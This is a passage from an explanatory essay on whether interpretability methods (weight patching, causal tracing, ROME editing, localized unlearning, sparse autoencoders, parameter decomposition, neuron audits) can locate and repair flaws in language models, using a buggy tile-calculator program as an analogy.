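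This makes it risky to ablate components one at a time. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, which examines how language models recover from corrupted input, ablates half or more of a layer's eight heads at once and tries several random combinations. Removing heads in groups leaves fewer backups in place but gives less information about any single head. Recovery from corrupted input also affects patching. If a model can partly reconstruct a damaged prompt, the corrupted run already contains some repair, so the effect of restoring a component will look smaller.

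Software can also have backups, such as a second server that takes over when the first one fails. But a developer normally has to add them, and the code shows when they switch on.

### Copying weights instead of activations

*Weight Patching*, published in April 2026, tries to separate components that merely pass on a behaviour from those whose weights produce it. It compares a base language model with a version that further training made better at following instructions. Both receive the same input. The method copies the weights of one component, an attention head or a neuron, from the further-trained model into the base model, and measures whether the base model becomes internally more like the further-trained one.

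The measurement needs an internal sign that the model is following an instruction. To get one, the study ran the trained version on prompts with and without a given instruction and averaged the differences between the resulting vectors at one layer. This gives a direction associated with the instruction. The score *F* is how closely a model's own vector matches that direction. The effect of a component *c* is then the share of the gap between the two models that it closes:

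effect of *c* = (*F*(base with *c* copied) − *F*(base)) / (*F*(trained) − *F*(base))

If the base model scores 0.2, the trained model scores 0.7, and the base model with one neuron copied from the trained model scores 0.3, then copying that neuron closes 0.1 of the 0.5 gap, or 20%.

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and instructions that a program can check, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters. The study also copied activations instead of weights from the trained version into the base model. Copying activations had the largest effects in attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed more to neurons in early layers.

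Further tests suggested why. Ablating a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring the same heads in the base model recovered little of it. The heads are needed, but they depend on a signal from earlier in the model. The early neurons were also needed, and restoring them alone brought back much of the behaviour. Later neurons passed both tests too, and their contributions were more directly related to the words the model produced. *Weight Patching* concludes that early neurons are the likely source of the signal, middle heads gather and direct it, and later neurons act on it.

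If this is right, tracing backwards from the middle heads should lead to the early neurons, and it partly does. On average, about 35% of the neurons found by tracing back from each of the 20 most important heads had also been found by copying weights. For the best-matching head, the figure was about 55%. Results were similar in two larger Llama models.

However, the behaviour comes from more than one place in the network. Ablating a fairly small set of early neurons could make it collapse abruptly, but no single neuron in the set accounted for it. Different instructions also relied on largely different neurons. In one test, copying the top 5% of the head and neuron weights recovered a substantial part of the ability, but in a model with 3 billion parameters that is still a great many weights.

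Testing every neuron this way is also slow. It took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for one with 13 billion parameters. A gradient-based shortcut takes seconds, but only about half of the top 1,000 neurons it found in the largest model matched those from the full test. The study also left out most of the available types of instruction because they didn't produce a clear enough direction.

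### The line that crashes

Programmers know the difference between a source and a relay from crashes. Suppose the tile program reads the area that one pack covers from a settings file, and the line that reads it stores 0 if the setting is missing. The program passes this 0 through several functions and crashes when it divides by it. The error message gives the line number of the division. Deleting that line (ablation) stops the crash, and giving it the right number (patching) makes the program work. Both tests therefore implicate the division, although it divides correctly and the fault is in the line that stored 0.

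*Weight Patching* is somewhat like copying single lines from a working version of the program into the broken one. Copying the line with the division would not help if it is the same in both versions, but copying the line that reads the setting would. A copied line that stops the crash doesn't always reveal the fault, though. If the working version also had a check for zero just before the division, copying that check would stop the crash too. This is probably one reason the paper calls its early neurons only "candidate" sources.

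As with locating a backdoor, finding the source of a flaw this way requires a version of the model without the flaw. Such a version may exist if further training introduced the flaw. *Weight Patching* studied an ability that the model's developers wanted. The early neurons are the source of that ability only in the sense that their weights differ from the base model's in a way that affects it. In the tile program, a programmer can tell that the stored value was wrong as well as different, because no pack covers 0 square metres.

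## Does knowing where something is stored show where to repair it?

Meng and colleagues traced facts in a language model partly because they wanted to change them. Restoring the output of neurons in the middle layers had large effects, so they designed an editing method, called ROME, that changes weights there. A programmer uses the same reasoning after tracing a wrong number of packs to the plus sign in line 1 and editing that line. But the place where a neural network stores something is a poor guide to where an edit will work, at least if the only test is the model's answer right after the edit. The location may matter more for whether the change lasts.

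### Tracing a fact and overwriting it

ROME changes one weight matrix, through which the neurons of a single layer write to the residual stream. For example, it can make a model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden" instead of "Spain". In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default, based on causal tracing results averaged over many facts.

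In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the averages hold for individual facts by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many, the largest effects were outside layers 4 to 9, the range where ROME and its successor MEMIT are known to work well. Some facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3, and others in layers 16 to 20.

If edits work best where the model stores the fact, ROME should do better at layer 6 on facts with a large tracing effect there. Hase and colleagues measured success as the share of the possible gain in the false answer's probability that an edit achieves:

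rewrite score = (*P*(Sweden, edited) − *P*(Sweden, original)) / (1 − *P*(Sweden, original))

If the probability of "Sweden" rises from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits tended to do slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Over the nine layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing adds only 0.1 percentage points once we know which layer ROME will edit.

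These figures call for caution because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. When almost every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the poor results in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with harder measures of success, such as whether the edit also changes the answer to a reworded question and whether it leaves similar facts alone. The uniformly high scores also show that an engineer can write "Sweden" into almost any layer, including layers where tracing finds no sign of "Spain".

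Perhaps injecting a false fact is just the wrong task for a map of true ones. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks:

| Task | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when noise obscures the university's name |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise obscures the university's name |

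They tested each task with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary training restricted to one layer or to five. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance remained, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when they used ordinary training for fact forcing, where tracing added about 3 points. That task imitates causal tracing most closely and has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than editing the layer that tracing picked out for each fact.

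Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer of a transformer adds to a running sum, so a large enough addition in one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. They did not test this hypothesis, and they point out a problem with it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so where information enters the sum should matter.

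Like the workaround in the tile program, a successful edit to a network is no evidence that the edited part was at fault. This weakens a common check on localization, in which researchers locate a part, edit it, and count the changed behaviour as confirmation. As Hase and colleagues point out, this doesn't rule out making the same change elsewhere, or show that the located part was the best place for it.

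Their study covers only short English prompts about simple facts and models no larger than GPT-J, so it can't rule out that location matters for other kinds of behaviour. The practice it questions has also continued. *The Tokens Remember* (September 2026) still describes locating a fact and then changing the weights there as the common procedure for editing and for a large family of unlearning methods.

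### Unlearning in the wrong place

Knowing where a fact is stored might seem to matter more for unlearning than for editing, because removing a fact, unlike overriding it, presumably requires changing the weights that hold it.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) ran the earliest direct test of whether localization methods can find such weights, in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They built two benchmarks. In the first, INJ, they trained a small, chosen set of weights on a new piece of information and checked whether the methods could identify that set. The second, DEL, uses text that a model memorized during its original training, so nobody knows the true location. They switched off the neurons that each method selected and measured how much of the text the model forgot. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods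 did find neurons that contribute to memorization, but removing these neurons often affected other memorized texts.

Those benchmarks test whether a method can find the right weights. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked whether finding them helps a model unlearn. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make the models forget a tenth of the answers and keep the rest. They ranked the rows of weights through which individual neurons write to the residual stream, and in each test they let unlearning change only 10% of the rows.

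To measure how well a model remembers an answer, Lee and colleagues counted how much of the answer it must see before it can finish it correctly. If it needs the first two words of a ten-word answer, the score is 0.8. Unlearning should lower this score for the answers to be forgotten and keep it high for the others. The two goals conflict, because stronger unlearning usually damages both sets of answers. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights of the original and the unlearned model in different proportions and plotted forgetting against retention for each blend. The area under the resulting curve summarises the trade-off, and a larger area is better:

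| Choice of rows | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

The Activations method picks the neurons with the strongest output while the model produces the answer. WAGLE and MemFlex use gradients to look for rows that matter for the unwanted answers and that unlearning can change without much harm to other answers. All three methods did worse than choosing rows at random. Random rows also did better on a second measure, which compares how much the model has forgotten when its general performance has dropped to 95% of its original level.

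MemFlex was designed for larger modules and WAGLE for single weights, so Lee and colleagues had to adapt both to rank rows. They therefore repeated the test with WAGLE's original procedure, and random choice still did slightly better. In two other variations, WAGLE had a marginally larger area than random rows (0.526 against 0.521, and 0.498 against 0.493) but did worse on the second measure both times.

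These results could simply mean that the three methods choose the wrong rows. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge in a known location:

1. They trained a model on the answers it should keep, changing all its weights.
2. They picked 10% of the rows at random and trained the model on the remaining answers, changing only those rows.
3. They unlearned these answers twice, once by changing only the planted rows and once by changing only an equally large random set of other rows.

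If location matters, the planted rows should have a clear advantage. These are the areas for four unlearning procedures:

| Procedure | Llama, planted | Llama, random | OLMo, planted | OLMo, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The planted rows did better in half of the comparisons and worse in the other half. No difference was statistically significant on either measure (all *p* > 0.3). With only five repetitions per setting, the tests could have missed a small advantage. But the largest gap in the table is 0.007, and results for the same setting typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between repetitions. A further test with invented personal records gave 0.482 for the planted rows and 0.473 for random ones, again with no significant difference.

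This is possible because the contributions to the residual stream are added together. Suppose a planted row adds 0.8 to one component of the stream whenever the model is asked about an invented author. Unlearning can reduce that contribution to zero, or it can train another neuron that is active on the same question to add −0.8. Later layers receive the same total either way. Lee and colleagues found something close to this when they trained the models to match, layer by layer, the neuron outputs of a model that had never seen the unwanted answers. Changing random rows reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the planted ones.

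If other neurons cancel the contribution, though, the planted row still contains what it learned.

### Planting personal data in known weights

Testing a model's answers can't show whether knowledge is gone or something else is cancelling it out. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, July 2026) therefore examines which weights unlearning changes and whether the knowledge returns.

They divided 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, drawn from all but a few parts of the network. They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of profiles and ordinary text. Training on a group's profiles changed only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change any weight. The goal was to make the models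 forget the details of people in three groups and keep those of people in the other three.

Even this planted location is very large. In the smaller model, 5% is tens of millions of weights, scattered at random. Boglioni and colleagues tried 1% and 2%, but neither model could memorize the details well enough. At 5%, both models still memorized less than when training could change every weight.

Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing unlearning methods. SimNPO trains the model away from the unwanted answers and can change any weight. AlphaEdit, which was developed from ROME, changes weights in layers that earlier tracing work had identified. The third, MemFlex, is one of the methods that Lee and colleagues tested. For comparison, Boglioni's team built a fourth method, OracleGrad, which is given the planted location and may change only the weights there. It uses a simple procedure that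 trains the model away from the answers to be forgotten and towards those to be kept.

To measure how precisely each method hit the planted weights, they scored every weight by how much unlearning changed it, or by how far the change reversed the effect of planting. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the planted location scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several ways of scoring and gave each method its best result. These are the figures for email addresses in the smaller model, with the percentage of each answer that the model still reproduced correctly:

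| Method | Precision | Answers to forget | Answers to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

Over both models and all four types of data, no existing method scored higher than 0.516. OracleGrad's high precision is expected, since it was given the answer. The more important result is that it removed the addresses more thoroughly than the other methods and did less harm than SimNPO, the strongest existing method. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of data, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5.

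Boglioni and colleagues then trained the unlearned models a little more on other personal data and checked whether the forgotten details came back. The fewest email addresses came back after OracleGrad, followed by SimNPO, while many were still recoverable after AlphaEdit and MemFlex.

The results differed for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. SimNPO's removal of these held up under further training as well as OracleGrad's did, although SimNPO's precision was barely above chance. In the larger model, no phone numbers returned after MemFlex either, a result Boglioni and colleagues treat as isolated and unexplained. Lasting removal therefore did not always require targeting the planted weights.

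### Why the two experiments can both be right

Lee and colleagues found that the planted location made no difference, while Boglioni and colleagues found that it helped. The results are compatible, mainly because the experiments measured different things.

Suppose the tile shop wants its software to stop revealing a former customer's phone number. A programmer can delete the number from the customer file or add a line that refuses to print it. Either change passes a test in which someone asks for the number. But if a later update overwrites the added line, the software can reveal the number again, because it is still in the file. Lee and colleagues tested their models straight after unlearning, when the two kinds of change look alike. Boglioni and colleagues also tested after the equivalent of an update. In their results, SimNPO made the model forget most of the email addresses without focusing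 particularly on the weights that held them, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' conclusion about models tested straight after unlearning.

The experiments also used different controls. Lee and colleagues compared two equally large sets of rows using the same unlearning procedure, so only the location varied. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its procedure, in how many weights it may change, and in being given the location. Boglioni and colleagues do not report testing OracleGrad on an equally large random set of weights, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from changing the right weights and how much from changing fewer of them.

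Other work makes it more plausible that location affects how long unlearning lasts. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared 30 models unlearned with five methods. Which weights moved mattered more than how far they moved from their original values. The study scored each model by the extent to which the changes fell on weights that are more important for the unwanted knowledge than for the rest. Models with higher scores tended to regain less of that knowledge. The rank correlation was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the distance moved. Location in that study is a matter of degree, however, because nearly every weight has some importance for both kinds of knowledge.

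*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a stronger result when developers planned for removal from the start. They confined the target knowledge to chosen weights during training, then removed those weights. Relearning the knowledge took about as much further training as teaching it to a model that had never seen the data, and several times as much as relearning it after a standard unlearning method.

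In all the planted cases, training confined the knowledge to the chosen weights. Ordinary training doesn't do this, so planted knowledge could mislead in the same way as artificial faults in software. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to models in which training changed every weight. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memory may not be very localized in ordinary models, and suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data could confine it to particular weights in advance. Unless developers have done that, an engineer can't be told where the knowledge is stored, because it may not be in any one place.

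### Finding the lookup instead of the answer

Causal tracing may also measure the wrong thing, because a part that only relays information can have a large effect on the model's final answer.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages in recalling a fact. When the model reads an athlete's name, neurons in certain layers add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream. Later parts of the model extract the sport and turn it into the next word. Guo and colleagues expected that methods that trace the output would favour these later parts. Editing them would leave the sport in the residual stream, where the model might still retrieve it when asked a differently worded question.

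To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations after each layer. The layers where accuracy rose quickly presumably add the information. For more varied facts, which don't fall into three categories, they first found the parts that directly affect the answer and then the neurons that supply those parts. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared training the lookup layers with training parts chosen by causal tracing, by a faster approximation of causal tracing, or at random, and with training the whole model. Each choice contained the same number of weights, except when they trained the whole model or all the neuron layers.

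In one test, Guo and colleagues replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones, using sentences such as "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", and then asked about the athletes in multiple-choice form. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to the new format, and they outperformed the other localized edits by more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts after edits to the lookup layers, and up to 63% after edits based on causal tracing.

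The activations support this explanation. After edits guided by tracing the output, the classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers, so these edits had left the fact in place and changed only how the model used it. After edits to the lookup layers, the classifiers had much more difficulty identifying the original sport.

Guo and colleagues present this as a qualification of what Hase and colleagues found. They agree that methods like causal tracing often do no better than training the whole model, but conclude that other ways of localizing can help. Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether an edit took effect in similar sentences, which is an easier test than a change of format. Guo and colleagues' result seems to me the best evidence that knowing where a model looks something up can improve a repair, but it covers a narrow case. When they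 changed the sport of every basketball player at once, the choice of parts made little difference. Only one of their tasks gave a useful test of whether facts return, because in the others the models relearned the facts too easily or hardly at all. The lookup layers are also whole layers of neurons, a much coarser location than a line of code.

### Locations that move during the repair

A line of code stays in the same place while a programmer fixes it, but repairing a network often means training it further, and training can change which parts perform a given function.

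Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed this process in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They worked with circuits, meaning small sets of parts and connections that together reproduce most of the model's behaviour on a task. For each connection, they measured how much the output changes when they patch it. They repeated this throughout training and added up the differences from the start:

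circuit distance = the sum, over all connections, of |effect now − effect at the start|

The circuits moved considerably, even for a task the model could already do with over 85% accuracy. Connections involving attention moved much more than those involving neurons.

This creates a problem for anyone who locates the important parts first and then trains only those, because freezing the other parts prevents training from shifting work to them. Chen and colleagues tested this on arithmetic, while also trying to preserve the model's ability to answer general science questions. They trained either the whole model, the 800 parts in the circuit, or 800 random parts. Training the circuit worked better than training the whole model, but not clearly better than training random parts. They suggest that changing fewer parts simplifies the training problem, whichever parts those are. The same effect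 could explain some of OracleGrad's advantage over SimNPO.

Knowledge is a partial exception, since it seems to depend more on neurons, which move less. Chen and colleagues compared unlearning of biological facts with unlearning of a simple skill, continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text:

| Unlearned | Parts trained | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological facts | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
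| Biological facts | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biological facts | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Pattern skill | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Pattern skill | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Pattern skill | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The circuit did better than random parts by about 0.02 on both measures for the facts, and by less than 0.01 for the skill. Chen and colleagues argue that localization has looked useful mainly because researchers tested it on knowledge. That would fit Guo and colleagues' good results with facts, but the differences in the table are small for such a general conclusion.

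Chen and colleagues also trained the whole model on arithmetic, extracted the circuit from the trained model, and then went back to the original model and trained only the parts in that circuit. This worked clearly better than training the circuit extracted from the original model. As a repair method it is circular, because the engineer has to complete the training to learn which parts to train. Software benchmarks have a similar circularity when they take a bug's location from the fix, but the faulty code existed before the fix, whereas the arithmetic circuit that worked best was partly a product of the training.

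### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Even an engineer who knows where something is stored must avoid damaging whatever else uses the same weights. Researchers have long suspected that removing unwanted knowledge does more harm when it is entangled with other knowledge, meaning that the two share internal structure.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026) by making models with different amounts of entanglement. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. For 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training, depending on the model, biology articles changed only the reserved weights, while a sample of other articles trained the model with the reserved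 parts switched off. The longer this phase lasted, the more clearly the models' internal vectors for biology articles separated from those for other articles, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

Wybitul and colleagues then made each model forget biology with three standard methods, none of which used information about the reserved weights, and compared the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the damage was about four times smaller in the most disentangled models than in the ordinarily trained model. With the third, it was about 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped. Two of the methods also did less damage to knowledge in neighbouring fields such as medicine and chemistry when the model was more disentangled.

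This suggests why the same unlearning method can be precise in one model and clumsy in another, even with the same data. But the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of entanglement from the effect of location. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that changing the training procedure may have altered other properties of the models. The procedure that separated biology from other subjects also pushed it into a small set of reserved weights, so the most disentangled models were probably also the ones in which biology had the clearest location. Unlearning usually did the most damage to the model trained in the ordinary way, which had no reserved location and is the most like the models people use.

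## Does superposition leave a flaw without a location?

When Wybitul and colleagues made models forget biology, the ordinarily trained model usually lost the most knowledge of other subjects, because they shared internal structure with biology. Superposition is one explanation for this sharing. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A search for the one neuron that holds a flawed feature will then fail, but the flaw may still have another kind of location.

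### Three features in two neurons

*Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the idea that a network can spread a concept over several units to 1986 work by Hinton and colleagues on what they called distributed representations. In the simplest case, there are as many neurons as features. Suppose two neurons have activations of (0.71, 0.71) when feature A is present and (0.71, −0.71) when feature B is. Both neurons respond to both features, so A is not located in either neuron alone. But the two directions are perpendicular, so an engineer can remove A completely without affecting B.

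Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues first described the idea in full in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where they trained tiny networks to store five features in two neurons. When every feature was always present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

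Three features are enough to show how this works:

| Feature | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three directions point to the corners of a triangle. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product: it multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. It then turns negative totals into zero. If only feature 2 is present, the readings are:

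feature 1: (−0.5 × 1) + (0.87 × 0) = −0.5, which becomes 0

feature 2: (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87) = 1

feature 3: (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × −0.87) = −0.5, which becomes 0

When only one feature is present, the network reads it at full strength and the other two at zero. Errors appear when features occur together. With features 1 and 2 both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the network reads each of them as 0.5 instead of 1. With all three present, the activations cancel out and the network detects nothing.

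This is why overlap causes little interference when features are rare, or "sparse," as researchers call them. If each of the three features appears independently in half of the inputs, two or more coincide in half of the inputs. If each appears in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. In the second case, storing the third feature helps the network a great deal and almost never causes interference.

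### Removing one of the three

Suppose the network reads road signs, and feature 2 is a response to stickers that makes it misread stop signs. One way to remove feature 2 is to set the second neuron to zero. Another is to subtract the feature's direction, *d*, from the activations, *x*, in proportion to how strongly it is present:

new *x* = *x* − (*x* · *d*) × *d*

Each cell in this table gives the readings for features 1, 2 and 3, in that order:

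| Feature present | Before | Second neuron zeroed | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.75 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 / 0 / 0.75 |

Zeroing the neuron weakens features 2 and 3 to 0.25 of their original strength and makes them impossible to tell apart. Subtracting the direction removes feature 2 entirely and weakens the other two to 0.75. So the flaw does have a location, but it is a direction across both neurons.

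A suspiciousness score would have identified the wrong unit here. If each test image contains one feature and the network fails exactly on the images with feature 2, the second neuron is above zero in every failing test and in no passing one. With an activation threshold of zero, its Tarantula and Ochiai scores are both 1, the highest possible.

The loss depends on how much the directions overlap. A feature whose direction has a dot product of *c* with the removed one keeps 1 − *c*² of its reading, and in the example *c* is −0.5. Directions in larger networks can overlap far less. Two random directions in a vector of 1,600 numbers, the size GPT-2 XL uses, typically have a dot product of about 1/√1600, or 0.025, so removing one reduces the other's reading by less than a tenth of one percent. But related features probably don't have random directions. If a model's directions for biology and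 chemistry had a dot product of 0.5, removing biology would again reduce chemistry's reading by a quarter.

The engineer could avoid this side effect by changing only the weights with which the next layer reads feature 2. The readings of features 1 and 3 would stay at 1. However, the stickers would still affect the activations, and another part of the network could respond to them. Similarly, the original sport stayed readable in early layers after some of the edits that Guo and colleagues tested.

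### Searching for directions

Engineers have to find a trained network's directions themselves, and serious efforts to do so began once researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

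The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to copy the first network's activations, *x*, by way of a wide hidden layer, *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

copy = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

cost = |*x* − copy|² + λ × (sum of *f*)

The first term of the loss penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises using many hidden units at once, and λ sets the balance. Each hidden unit adds one fixed direction to the copy, given by its column in *W*₂. In the example above, an autoencoder with three hidden units should learn the three corners of the triangle, since that lets it copy most inputs with a single unit. Researchers then label each unit by looking at the inputs that activate it, and can subtract its direction to see what changes.

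Researchers choose the number of hidden units, and the features depend on that choice. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder may replace one unit for stickers with separate units for round and square ones. In feature absorption, a general unit stops responding to cases that a more specific unit covers. A unit for stickers might then not respond to red stickers, so removing its direction would leave part of the flaw in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists both as known failures of the method, along with duplicated features and units that never activate.

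It also lists features that change with the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. This may be the most awkward failure for fault localization. The plus sign in line 1 stays in the same place each time the program is read. But if one training run of the autoencoder places a flaw in a single feature and the next run, on the same model, divides it between two others, the flaw's location depends partly on the run.

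An autoencoder's copy also leaves things out, and searching through the features will not find a flaw that lies in what the copy omits. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much is lost by replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the copy. The model then usually predicted the next token only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. These were the best autoencoders of the time, and later ones may do better. Results in practice have also been mixed. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of how well methods detect and control concepts in a model.

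Researchers can also find structure that training never put there. In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, see the same problem in research on neural networks. Sparse autoencoders, and even some causal methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. A random network may pass on structure already in its input.

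Ranking features by how closely they correlate with failure can pick out many unrelated ones. Out of 10,000 features that have nothing to do with the failure, a test with a 1% false alarm rate will flag about 100. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every finding against explicit alternative explanations, and a random network is an obvious place to start. Some features clearly reflect what a trained model has learned, but a convincing label is weak evidence of a flaw's location.

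### Dividing up the weights

A direction in the activations describes what a network represents. Someone who wants to repair the network would rather know which weights compute the wrong thing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to find out by dividing the weights themselves into parts. Their method, called VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

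*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, *v*, from its input and writes one direction, *u*, to its output. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so three pieces can read the three features that share two neurons. Adding a remainder term makes the sum equal the matrix exactly.

Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so VPD has to choose among them. Another network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down so that as few pieces as possible count as important on each input. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when the unimportant pieces are weakened or removed in any combination. Checking every combination is impossible, so VPD searches for the ones that change the output most.

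That search deals with a weakness of ordinary ablation. When either of two neurons is enough to activate a third, as in the earlier example, both look unimportant until someone removes them together. VPD would therefore have to count at least one of them as important, but either would satisfy its rule. Where a network has true backups, the choice of location may therefore remain arbitrary.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The resulting pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features from comparable methods that work on activations, and they showed less splitting. In the attention layers, the pieces often spanned several heads, so a head was not the natural unit there. As a proof of concept, the team used the pieces to manually rewrite the part of the model that predicts emoticons, and the change had the expected effect.

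This is closer to editing a line of code than anything in the work on autoencoders, but the model is about 90 times smaller than GPT-J. Bushnaq and colleagues call such pieces strong candidates for the network's real mechanisms if they meet all the requirements, but add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks.

### The return to single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the broadest version of this argument in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had earlier helped create the opposite view. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and researchers took it as a leading example of superposition. Cammarata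 now says that they misread it, because no later neuron combines those dog neurons to recover the car feature.

The new claims are based on how neurons behave in current models. In many of these, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation can be strongly positive or negative. A positive activation adds the neuron's output weights to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts them. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and judges them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small, related secondary ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

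Older estimates were far lower. In 2023, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer architectures, and much of the remaining mixture to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

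Cammarata admits that the number of neurons with one job depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether that is one job or three depends on how weak an activation the researcher counts, and the essay treats the 90% figure as a rough guide. The choice of threshold, which made DeepFault's scores so unstable, therefore matters here too, though it affects how a neuron is labelled rather than how suspicious neurons are ranked.

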